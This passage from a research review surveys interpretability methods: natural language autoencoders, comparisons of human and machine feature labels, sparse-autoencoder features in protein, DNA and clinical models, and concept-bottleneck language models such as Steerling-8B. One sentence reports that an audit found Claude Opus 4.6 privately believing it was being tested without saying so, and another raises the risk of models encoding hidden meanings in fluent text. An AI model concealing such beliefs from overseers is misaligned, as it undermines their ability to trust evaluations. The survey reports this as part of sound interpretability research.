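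*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that describes a whole list of activations in words instead of giving each unit a fixed label. One copy of a language model learns to write the description, and another learns to rebuild the activations from it. The two copies are trained together, with the sole goal of making the rebuilt activations match the originals. The method works like a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features.

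Nothing in this training directly rewards descriptions for being readable or faithful, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which an ordinary phrase means something else. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used them to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers rightly confirmed their case studies with other methods, since a reader can't tell from a fluent description which parts of it the activations support.

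### Do people write better labels?

Comparisons between human and machine labels have given mixed results. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's labels were worse than human ones, while EleutherAI found in 2024 that labels from language models were similar to human ones. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent for image models that can generate and edit pictures to test hypotheses about a neuron. Its creators built artificial neurons whose function they knew, and human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people with the same tools.

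Machine labels scored higher than human ones in a study of features from BERT, an early language model. A language model wrote new texts to fit each label, and the score measured how strongly these texts activated the feature. This method probably favours machine labels somewhat, since a language model may write better-fitting texts from the kind of description that language models produce.

*Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) studied a related task that involved no neurons, in which people and GPT-4 listed concepts to describe the difference between two groups of photos, such as supermarkets and another kind of scene. When 265 people chose which of two lists described the difference better, they preferred the human list to GPT-4's 69 percent of the time. But the people who wrote the lists had looked at the photos, while GPT-4 had received only the names of the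 objects in them, and each human list combined the ideas of three people. The study therefore doesn't show that people would write better lists than GPT-4 if both had the same information.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, from March 2026, is the most relevant recent comparison. It had an agent explain the parts of circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task inside a language model, and compared its explanations with ones that human researchers had written. The agent appeared competitive, but the study found that the agreement hid serious problems with this kind of test. One risk is that a language model has read the published explanations and repeats them without discovering anything. The human explanations may also be incomplete, in which case an agent would lose points for finding something new.

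The study proposes a way to test descriptions that needs no human explanation. If two components do the same thing, replacing one with the other shouldn't change the model's behaviour much, so the test swaps components and checks whether the result fits their descriptions. This would be especially useful for concepts in M−H, where there is no human answer to compare with. But the test can't show whether a description makes sense to people, since two components could share a description that is equally misleading for both.

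### What people still do

Machines can now write, test and revise a label without help, but people decide what counts as passing. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while Goodfire's simulation test concentrated on strong ones. The right choice depends on how the label will be used, so no automatic score can settle it. A rough label may be enough to find neurons worth studying, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

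The audit's researchers had to remove ambiguous sentences because even they couldn't tell whether some phrases fit a label. According to Feldhus and Kopf, human evaluation is less common in this field than in related areas of language research, partly because it is expensive and because it is hard to say what a neuron with several meanings does. As a result, language models evaluate many of the labels that language models write. If the labelling model and the judging model make the same mistake, a high score may only show that they agree.

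Some researchers avoid language models for this reason. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied an image generator and worried that a language model would miscount objects, misjudge their positions or mention things that weren't there. They instead used programs that recognise objects and outline them in each generated picture. A feature gets the label "apple" only if the places where it is active overlap enough with the outlines of apples. Such a label is easier to verify than a sentence, but the method can only label features for objects that the programs recognise, which excludes features for things without an outline, such as a style of painting.

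Every automated method takes its vocabulary from an existing source, such as a list of objects or the labelling model's training texts. Most of the work Feldhus and Kopf survey is on English text from the web, where a language model can usually produce the right word and an ordinary reader can check it. They recommend trying automated labels in specialised areas such as law and medicine. The right word in these areas may be a technical term, and it takes an expert to notice when a label only sounds like a technical term.

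## Protein and genome models checked against biological databases

Experts have spent decades labeling proteins and genes in public databases with biology's large technical vocabulary. A program can therefore compare a network's features with human concepts without a person or a language model judging each match.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, mostly of 20 kinds. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token and learns to predict hidden ones from the rest of the chain. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on each of the six layers of the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters. It then compared the autoencoders' features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt protein database that human curators have reviewed. Swiss-Prot records, for example, which amino acids bind a metal and which stretch of the chain forms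 a domain, a section with its own structure or function.

### Scoring a match

Simon and Zou scaled each feature's activations to run from 0 to 1 and counted the feature as active above a threshold, choosing the best of five thresholds for each pair of feature and concept. They then calculated

$$P = \frac{\text{active amino acids that have the label}}{\text{all active amino acids}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{labelled domains with at least one active amino acid}}{\text{all labelled domains}}$$

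and combined precision $P$ and recall $R$ into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall is normally the fraction of labelled amino acids on which a feature is active, but here it is the fraction of labelled domains, because many features are much more specific than the database's labels. One feature was active on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a section of the protein several hundred amino acids long. It was never active outside these domains, so its precision was 1, but it covered only 1.1 percent of the labelled amino acids. The usual formula would give it an $F_1$ of about 0.02. Its adjusted $F_1$ is 1 because it was active in all 45 domains in the test.

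Simon and Zou counted a feature as a match if its score exceeded 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The table shows the results for the best layer. The last column shows a control in which they shuffled ESM-2's parameters before training the autoencoder.

| | Neurons | Features | Features after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 320 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Units that match a concept | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
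| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

The 55-fold difference between 46 and 2,548 exaggerates the advantage of features, since there are 32 times as many features as neurons. About 14 percent of neurons match a concept, compared with at most 25 percent of features. The true share is probably lower, because the method counts a feature twice if it matches two concepts, and Simon and Zou elsewhere put it below 20 percent. The number of different concepts matched is a better measure, and it is still much higher for features.

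The comparison favours features in two other ways. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders per layer and kept the one that best matched Swiss-Prot, but made no such selection for the neurons. They also scaled each neuron from its lowest value to its highest, so a neuron that marks a concept with strongly negative values would not count. The "neurons" here are entries in the residual stream, so the result is weak evidence about the MLP neurons that Cammarata and Goodfire studied.

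The shuffled network is a more convincing control. Its autoencoder had as many features, and so as many chances to match something by luck, but none matched a biological concept, though hundreds matched single kinds of amino acid. Swiss-Prot's more complex concepts therefore easily distinguish the trained network from the shuffled one. Automated labels had failed to make this distinction for language models.

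The label a feature matches can still be the wrong name for it. Three features matched Swiss-Prot's label for a barrel-shaped structure in one family of bacterial transport proteins. One scored 0.998 and responded almost exclusively to that family. The other two scored 0.79 and 0.61 because they also responded to similar barrels in other proteins, so a broader label would suit them better.

ESM-2 also had no matching feature for about two thirds of the 433 concepts. The model's small size probably explains some of this, since a later version of *InterPLM* reports substantially more concepts in an ESM-2 with 650 million parameters.

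### Features that match nothing

More than 80 percent of the features had no match in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe a random sample of 1,200 features, some with matches and some without. For each feature, Claude received the database records of about 40 proteins, the feature's highest activation in each protein and the amino acids where that activation occurred. Claude then used each description to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins, as in OpenAI's test. The median correlation between the predicted and actual values was 0.72.

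The descriptions were nearly as good for features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly as for those that matched it well. One poorly matched feature responds to a helix built from a repeating pattern of six amino acids, which has no Swiss-Prot label and occurs in proteins with many different functions. But Claude also saw the new proteins' names, families and functions, so it could often rely on what biologists had already written about them. The test also didn't cover where in the protein the feature was active.

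Some activations had no matching label because the database was incomplete. One feature is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern that binds metal in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. In the unlabelled protein, the region around the amino acid where the feature was active looked very similar to the labelled ones, so Simon and Zou checked InterPro, another protein database, which lists a Nudix motif for that protein. This confirms that the protein has the motif, but not that the motif is exactly where the feature was active.

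The example shows that a feature can find an error in a database, but the finding isn't a biological discovery because InterPro already had the answer. A review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, asked whether simpler tools would also have found the error. Biologists routinely use the program BLAST to find similar proteins and copy labels from them, and UniProt has a second section, TrEMBL, with automatic annotations. The feature would be much more useful if it found motifs that these tools miss.

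Simon and Zou also used a feature to suggest labels missing from the database. The feature responds to enzymes that transfer sugars, and in one of them the amino acids that activate it are next to known binding sites for a sugar compound and magnesium. Other enzymes that activate the feature have no binding sites listed in the database, so the researchers proposed the corresponding positions as binding sites. They say these proposals still need validation.

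### New concept, missing label or artefact?

An unmatched feature may represent something biologists don't know or something they know but haven't entered in the database, or it may not represent anything the network learned. Each possibility requires different evidence to establish.

To check whether a feature is an artefact, researchers can train a second autoencoder and see whether the feature reappears, or change the feature and see whether the model's predictions change in a sensible way. Simon and Zou changed features for collagen, a protein with the amino acid glycine at every third position. When they strengthened these features at one glycine and hid the amino acid three positions further on, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Features that respond to any glycine affected predictions only at the position where the researchers changed them. The collagen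 features therefore influenced predictions in the expected pattern, but the researchers tried only a few short sequences.

To rule out a missing label, researchers have to search other databases and look for similar proteins. Even a thorough search may not settle the question. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a major database of short protein motifs contained only about 350 in 2025, because identifying one by experiment takes a lot of work. An expert may also know a pattern that no database lists.

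A feature that passes both checks is a good candidate for a new concept, but it may still have no biological function. Related proteins inherit shared patterns from a common ancestor, and a model can use these patterns to predict amino acids whether or not the patterns have a function. The most direct test would be to alter the amino acids the feature marks and measure whether the protein still works. Simon and Zou did not do this for any of their unmatched features.

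*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features that match known concepts with laboratory measurements of how much function proteins lose through different mutations. The more positions at which a mutation weakened one of these features, the more function the protein lost, even though the researchers had not used the laboratory results to find the features. The same comparison could help identify which features that match no known concept are worth testing.

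*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced the effects of all the features in one layer of Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Features without annotations dominated the most connected positions, so studying only the annotated features would have given a misleading picture of how the model works.

### A virus feature in Evo 2

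Evo 2 is a DNA language model developed by the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners. It was trained on the genomes of bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms to predict the next base, one of the four letters of the genetic code. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues worked with Goodfire to train a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on one layer of the 7-billion-parameter version.

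A language model can't label these features just by looking at the DNA that activates them, and Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* notes that even experts struggle to read DNA directly. The researchers therefore started from a known concept and looked for the feature that fits it best. For each feature $i$, they calculated

$$d_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{inside}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{outside}}$$

where the two terms are the feature's average activation inside and outside the regions that have the label. If a feature averages 0.9 inside and 0.1 outside, the difference is 0.8. A feature for bacterial DNA in general might average 0.9 in both, and the subtraction removes it. Like a probe, this search can only find concepts that people already have.

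One of the concepts was the prophage, a virus's DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. The Evo 2 feature that best matched it was also active on spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as part of the CRISPR immune system. The feature stayed active when the researchers scrambled the spacers, and they conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences. That is plausible, but a scrambled spacer is no longer viral DNA, so the feature must be responding to something else, probably the surrounding repeats. It may therefore combine two virus-related patterns, one for prophages and one for CRISPR.

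The feature was also active in places that geNomad, the program that supplied the labels, had not marked as viral. The researchers examined the three strongest cases and found genes that often occur in prophages. They present this as a sign that features could improve genome annotation.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. Accuracy was measured with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, an existing program, scored about 0.79. The feature worked well in some genomes, but in others it was active in many places without prophages. Its score is impressive for a single feature, but biologists who want to find prophages would do better with geNomad.

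Lindsey and colleagues also looked for prophages missing from their reference data. They collected 305 unlabelled regions that at least two of the models in their benchmark had marked as viral, and reviewed each by hand.

| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely virus | 22 |
| Possible virus | 92 |
| Weak signs of a virus | 113 |
| Other DNA that can move between genomes | 47 |
| Unlikely to be a virus | 31 |

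These regions came from many models, so the table doesn't measure the accuracy of Evo 2's feature. But it gives some idea of what unlabelled activations may represent. Only 7 percent of the regions were likely to be missing labels, and many of the others contained mobile DNA that resembles a prophage. The reviewers looked for familiar viral genes, such as those for the head and tail, so they could have classified an unfamiliar virus as a weak signal.

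Brixi and colleagues also found features for exons, the parts of a gene that remain in its final RNA message, and introns, which the cell cuts out. They tested these features on a gene of the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data, and the features marked the exons and introns correctly. However, the training data did include the African elephant's genome, and they derived the mammoth's exon positions from the elephant's. The test shows that the features work on a new genome similar to one the model had seen, but not whether they work on a very different one.

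### What biologists did by hand

People made many of the choices about which Evo 2 features to report. Goodfire focused on layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on an initial inspection. For the short DNA patterns where regulatory proteins attach, the researchers ranked candidate features automatically, selected the final ones by eye, and used software to compare the selected patterns with a database of known binding sites. They also chose the exon and intron features partly by eye. The published examples therefore show that Evo 2 has some clear features, but not how clear a typical feature is. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports a broader comparison, in which Evo 2's features were more interpretable than its raw activations in 42 of 55 tests.

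Experts are even more important when a feature has no label. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features that predict how well nanobodies, a kind of small antibody fragment, withstand heat. Some features marked chemical bonds already known to stabilise these proteins, and others marked amino acids whose role nobody had described. The study proposes these amino acids only as candidates, and acknowledges that interpreting features physically still relies heavily on manual analysis by experts.

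### Hypotheses tested on new data

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) found little evidence that two single-cell models, Geneformer and scGPT, had learned how genes control one another. Between 29 and 59 percent of the models' features matched gene databases. But even in an analysis covering several tissues, Kendiukhov found evidence of regulatory knowledge for only 5 of 48 transcription factors, proteins that regulate genes.

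In a second study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched features off and used the effects on other features to predict how genes would respond. When checked against data from CRISPRi, a laboratory technique that suppresses chosen genes, 56.4 percent of the predictions had the right direction, compared with about 50 percent from guessing. Kendiukhov concludes that the models mostly represent which genes tend to be active together, not which gene causes a change in another. A feature can therefore match a database very well and still poorly predict experimental results.

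A more promising hypothesis came from a model that detects Alzheimer's disease in blood samples. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a study of Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente. Pleiades takes as input the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood, along with the methylation on those fragments, chemical tags that affect which genes are active. Prima Mente had trained a classifier on top of Pleiades using samples from 81 people, about half with Alzheimer's.

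Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire expected methylation to matter most. Probes could predict both methylation and fragment length from the model's activations, but this didn't show which one the classifier used. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients, much as TCAV does, to estimate how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

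The researchers turned this into a hypothesis they could test without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people and kept the 11 measurements that were useful in at least 90 percent of the samples. They then used a simple formula to combine these into a score for each person.

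Goodfire then tested the formula on 25 people from a separate group, which differed in age and in how doctors diagnosed the disease. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without the disease. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Information used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
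| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Which cells the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some information about the disease, since its interval lies above 0.5. The evidence that it works better than methylation is much weaker. If the two results were independent, the difference of 0.23 would be only about 1.4 standard errors. They come from the same 25 people, so a direct comparison might be more precise, but Goodfire doesn't give one.

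Goodfire calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. That claim is premature for a test on 25 people that Goodfire and its partner ran themselves. Goodfire is more careful in the study, where it describes the work as an early proof of concept and warns that fragment length may reflect how researchers collected the data instead of the disease. Goodfire also tested the formula on people with Parkinson's disease, where the AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, and suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But the formula could also have failed on the new data because a laboratory prepared the samples differently.

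Researchers already study fragment length for the early detection of cancer, so it is not itself a concept in M−H. They know that a length of 167 bases corresponds to DNA wrapped around a single protein spool, plus a short connecting piece. Its connection with Alzheimer's may be new. Because fragment length was already familiar, the researchers could recognise what the nine features had in common, measure it directly and build a test that others can repeat. This made the result much easier to use than AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts. Goodfire reports that validation in larger groups is under way. If it succeeds, laboratory work will still have to establish why the fragments differ in people with Alzheimer's.

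## Building a language model around a library of named concepts

Most of the methods so far look for concepts in a network that is already trained. Researchers can also choose the concepts first and train the network to use them.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced the best-known design of this kind, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. The first part of the network predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and the second part computes the answer from those predictions alone. In a network that grades knee X-rays, for example, the first part might estimate how narrow the joint space is and whether there are bone spurs, and the second part turns these estimates into a grade. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the answers. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that prediction and get a new grade.

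The weak point of this design is leakage, in which a concept's score carries information beyond what its name describes. Suppose the score for bone spurs can be any number between 0 and 1. The first part could give 0.90 for a clear spur in an older patient and 0.91 for one in a younger patient, and the second part could learn to use the difference. A doctor would read both scores as "yes" and wouldn't notice that the grade also depends on age.

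*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues found significant leakage in 2021 when both parts of the network learned together, even if the concepts were explicitly decorrelated. In another study in the survey, bottleneck models still predicted a concept after researchers covered the part of the image that showed it, so the models must have relied on something else in the image.

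One proposed explanation is that a short list of concepts can't capture everything the answer depends on, so training puts the rest into the concepts' scores. Several designs therefore add unnamed concepts or a path around the bottleneck. This makes training less likely to put extra information into the named concepts' scores, but the answer then depends partly on information that has no name.

A language model that can write about anything would need thousands of concepts, too many for people to label in trillions of words of training text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs automated both listing the concepts and labelling the text. They built a concept library, Atlas, and a language model that uses it, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They require a concept to be something a person would recognise,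 so AlphaZero's unnamed ideas would not qualify.

### How Atlas collects and names concepts

Atlas started from 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code. A program cut them into 44 million chunks, typically about 150 to 256 tokens long. Mistral Small, an open-weight language model, then gave each chunk tags for traits such as topic, purpose and tone, with 10 to 15 tags per chunk on average. For example, a passage about the video game Pokémon received the tags "gaming", "how-to" and "shiny-mechanics".

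This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Many meant nearly the same thing, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". The researchers converted each tag into a list of 768 numbers, so that tags with similar meanings had similar lists. They then used k-means to sort the tags into 80,000 clusters. Mistral Small rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and the researchers discarded about 17,000 clusters with low ratings.

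Mistral Small then read 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster and wrote a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description. A program found clusters with similar names and descriptions, and a language model merged them, leaving about 33,600 concepts. The researchers added 126 labels from fixed lists, mostly for tone and references to demographic groups, bringing the total to 33,732.

To label the rest of the training text, Madsen and colleagues trained a much smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million of the chunks. It labelled 11 billion chunks, or about 1.5 trillion tokens. Its labels are noticeably worse than the original ones, averaging 2.94 rather than 3.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that a concept is moderately present in a chunk. The researchers count any score of 2 or more as a success, although the judge's instructions define 2 as a tangential or surface-level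 connection.

Mistral Small was again the judge, so the same model wrote the tags, filtered and named the clusters, and assessed the results. People who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher, which suggests that the judge was not too lenient. But a model may still give a plausible name to a cluster that means nothing to people, and then rate the name highly.

### Do people recognise the concepts?

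Madsen and colleagues tested this with a study in two phases. For each concept $c$, they listed the words $w$ with the highest lift:

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

A word's lift measures how much more common the word is in chunks with the concept than in all chunks. If a word makes up 0.2 percent of the words in chunks about tax law and 0.01 percent of the words in all chunks, its lift is 20. The researchers excluded very rare words, which can get a high lift by chance.

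In the first phase, nine people saw only these word lists, for 100 concepts from all areas of the library. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Most concepts received about three responses, and there were 303 in total. The average rating was 3.52. Participants found a recognisable concept (a rating of 4 or 5) in 55 percent of responses, were unsure in 27 percent and considered the words incoherent in 17 percent. They agreed unanimously on whether a list was coherent for only 53 percent of the concepts.

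In the second phase, eight people rated from 1 to 5 how well names fitted the same word lists. Each set contained the Atlas name, normally two names that participants had written in the first phase, and the names of two other concepts as distractors. One distractor was a nearby concept in a subject classification, and the other had a similar name. The raters didn't know where any name came from and never rated names they had written. In eight cases, a deliberately generic name replaced a missing human one.

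| Name | Average fit | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 | 205 |
| Written by a participant | 3.50 | 402 |
| Concept with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
| Nearby concept in the classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Generic name | 1.62 | 8 |

Atlas names received a 4 or 5 in 79 percent of ratings, compared with 63 percent for human names. In direct comparisons, the Atlas name had a 62 percent probability of winning (95 percent interval: 58 to 66 percent). A statistical model that allowed for differences between raters and concepts also favoured Atlas, but with more uncertainty about the size of the advantage.

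This is good evidence that Mistral Small names clusters at least as well as one person working alone, but weaker evidence about the library as a whole. The second phase covered only 34 concepts, and 160 of the 205 sets of ratings were for the 20 concepts that all eight people rated.

Mistral Small and the participants also had different information. Mistral Small had seen the tags, which were already short descriptions of topics, while the participants had to guess the topic from single words. This probably helped Mistral Small with technical subjects, where a participant might recognise the field but not know the right term. But the raters compared the names with the word lists, which only the participants had seen. In the study of photo groups by Barua and colleagues, where people had the better information, raters preferred the human descriptions.

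The incoherent lists are more concerning. If 17 percent of the library had lists this poor, that would be more than 5,000 concepts. Some may be good concepts with uninformative word lists, but nobody has checked them one by one.

### Putting the library into the model

The study tested the library's names but not whether Steerling uses the concepts as named. Steerling writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, which start blank and which it can fill in any order. Its concept module comes after all the ordinary layers, just before the model computes a score for each possible token. The module splits the final activations $h$ into three parts:

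$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $K_i$ is the vector of a named concept and $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly it is present. $U_j$ and $u_j$ are the corresponding vector and strength for each of the 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left over. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

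Suppose the activations $h$ are (1, 0.7) and the score for the word "court" is $h \cdot (2, 1)$, or 2.7. A named concept for law contributes (0.8, 0) to $h$, an unnamed concept contributes (0, 0.5), and the residual is (0.2, 0.2). Their shares of the score are 1.6, 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 2.7. A user can see exactly how much each concept contributed to the word's score.

This exactness doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, because any list of numbers equals any chosen vectors plus a residual. With the residual included, the rest of the model receives the same activations as it would without the module. The decomposition does more than relabel those activations only if training makes the model depend on the concepts.

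Training therefore has several goals besides predicting the text. The named concepts have to match the annotator's labels, which apply to a whole chunk and not to single tokens. If $k_{c,t}$ is the strength of concept $c$ at token $t$, its strength in the chunk is

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

Strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 combine to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93, so one clear occurrence is enough to make the result high. The unnamed concepts have to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and training penalizes correlation between the two. Training also removes the residual at random so that the model doesn't rely on it.

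To limit leakage, the researchers replaced the model's concept strengths with the annotator's labels, always at first and later about half the time. Training the model to predict text can't add hidden information to these labels, because another model has already set them. But no labels are available when people use the model, so the researchers phased out the replacement in the last stage of training, and from then on the strengths could leak information again.

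### How much work do the named concepts do?

Steerling recognises the concepts fairly well. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports an AUROC of 96.2 percent on new text, compared with 50 percent for guessing. However, the score measures agreement with the annotator's labels, so the model may have learned the annotator's mistakes too.

The technical paper instead reports an average prediction error of 0.002, which is little evidence that the model predicts concepts well. If a chunk has eight labels, a model that gave each of the 33,732 concepts the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have an error of about 0.002.

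Madsen and colleagues measure how much the output depends on concepts by adding up the absolute values of the three contributions and calculating the share that doesn't come from the residual. In the "court" example, this share is 2.1 out of 2.7, or 78 percent. Steerling's average was 87.6 percent before its instruction training.

That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and in the example the named concept contributes only 59 percent. Ignoring the signs of the contributions can also make the concepts look more important than they are. If the named concepts contribute 5, the unnamed ones −5 and the residual 1, the measure gives 91 percent, although the concepts cancel out and the final score equals the residual.

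Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual, it chose sensible endings for texts about 31 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the same model with a residual. The residual therefore seems to help during training, even if the finished model hardly needs it. Removing the unnamed concepts as well would be a much better test of the library.

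Another test is to strengthen a concept and see whether the model writes about it. The researchers did this for 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's vector to the activations in several layers. A language model rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept was present and on quality, and the researchers combined the two averages into one score.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
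|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding its vector, after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Adding its vector, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The researchers explain that the model had never encountered such changes in training, so they trained it to respond to them. This improved the results, but the combined score only matched that of a simple prompt to the earlier model. Giving each concept a vector in the architecture evidently doesn't guarantee that the vector works as a control.

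### The cost in performance

Guide Labs wants to show that a model built around readable concepts can be about as capable as an ordinary one. The table gives average scores on standard benchmarks for Steerling and five open models of similar size. Its two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Base model (%) | After instruction training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
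| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the base model as within about 10 percent of its competitors' average, although the competitors used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, Steerling was about 26 percent below the average of the other five models. It's hard to tell how much of either gap is due to the concepts, because the models also differ in data and training methods.

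The fairest comparison is between versions of the same network with and without the concept module. The researchers trained such pairs in many sizes, for two types of language model, and concluded that the module carries a small penalty that stays the same as the networks grow. That is plausible, since the module takes up 89 percent of the parameters in their smallest networks but only about 4 percent in Steerling.

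But the training budgets of the two versions overlap only between roughly 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times as much as the largest of these experiments, and there is no version of it without concepts to compare it with. The claim that concepts do little harm at Steerling's size is therefore an extrapolation.

### Training on similarity instead of names

Researchers can also make a network represent things more as people do without naming any concepts, by training it on which things people consider similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for image models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). They trained a teacher model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, then used its judgements on many more pictures to adjust existing vision models.

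The adjusted models matched people's judgements more closely, both on fine distinctions and on broad ones, such as between animals and tools. They also did better on several ordinary tasks, including recognising pictures unlike those in their training data, so making a model more like people need not make it less capable. But two systems can both rate a wolf as more like a dog than like a car for different reasons, and similarity training doesn't produce a readable list of those reasons.

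### What a fixed library leaves out

Atlas is very unlikely to contain a concept that people lack, because its tags come from a language model describing mostly human texts, and the filter discards clusters in which that model finds no common theme. A chess library built this way would probably include the bishop pair and king safety, but not whatever connects the positions behind AlphaZero's bishop move to g5.

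New ideas can still appear as new combinations of familiar concepts. In *Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space*, Uddin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted unlabelled photos into new categories using only scores for named attributes. The method might describe a group of dogs as "four-legged, furry, wide mouth". On one standard set of photos, it was 92.6 percent accurate, compared with 93.4 percent for a method without named concepts. However, familiar attributes may fit a new category without capturing what makes it new.

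Steerling's module is also limited by its position in the model. It describes the activations the model uses to choose a token, but not how the earlier layers produced them. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. If a model solved a problem in an unfamiliar way, the module might list only the topics of the answer.

An unfamiliar concept could still end up among the 101,196 unnamed ones. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the company names these after training by looking at which tokens each vector makes more likely. The company found concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages, and for broken text encoding. On its own measure of coherence, unnamed concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for concepts from the library.

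These discoveries show that the model learned useful distinctions missing from the library, but people already know all of them. This method would probably miss an idea that people lack, as would automated labelling of neurons, because someone has to recognise a theme in the tokens.

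## New words for concepts that have no name

People can coin a word for a concept before they understand the concept. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words (neologisms) both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. These words would be a start on the shared language that Kim called for in 2022.

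### Why existing words mislead

The argument assumes that people and machines divide the world differently, even where they seem to agree. Researchers at OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name encourages people to assume that the neuron responds to sentiment as they understand it. Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment$_M$, with M for machine, to remind readers that the neuron's concept only overlaps with the human one. A researcher who had written wolf$_M$ for the image classifier's concept of a wolf might have noticed sooner that it depended on snow.

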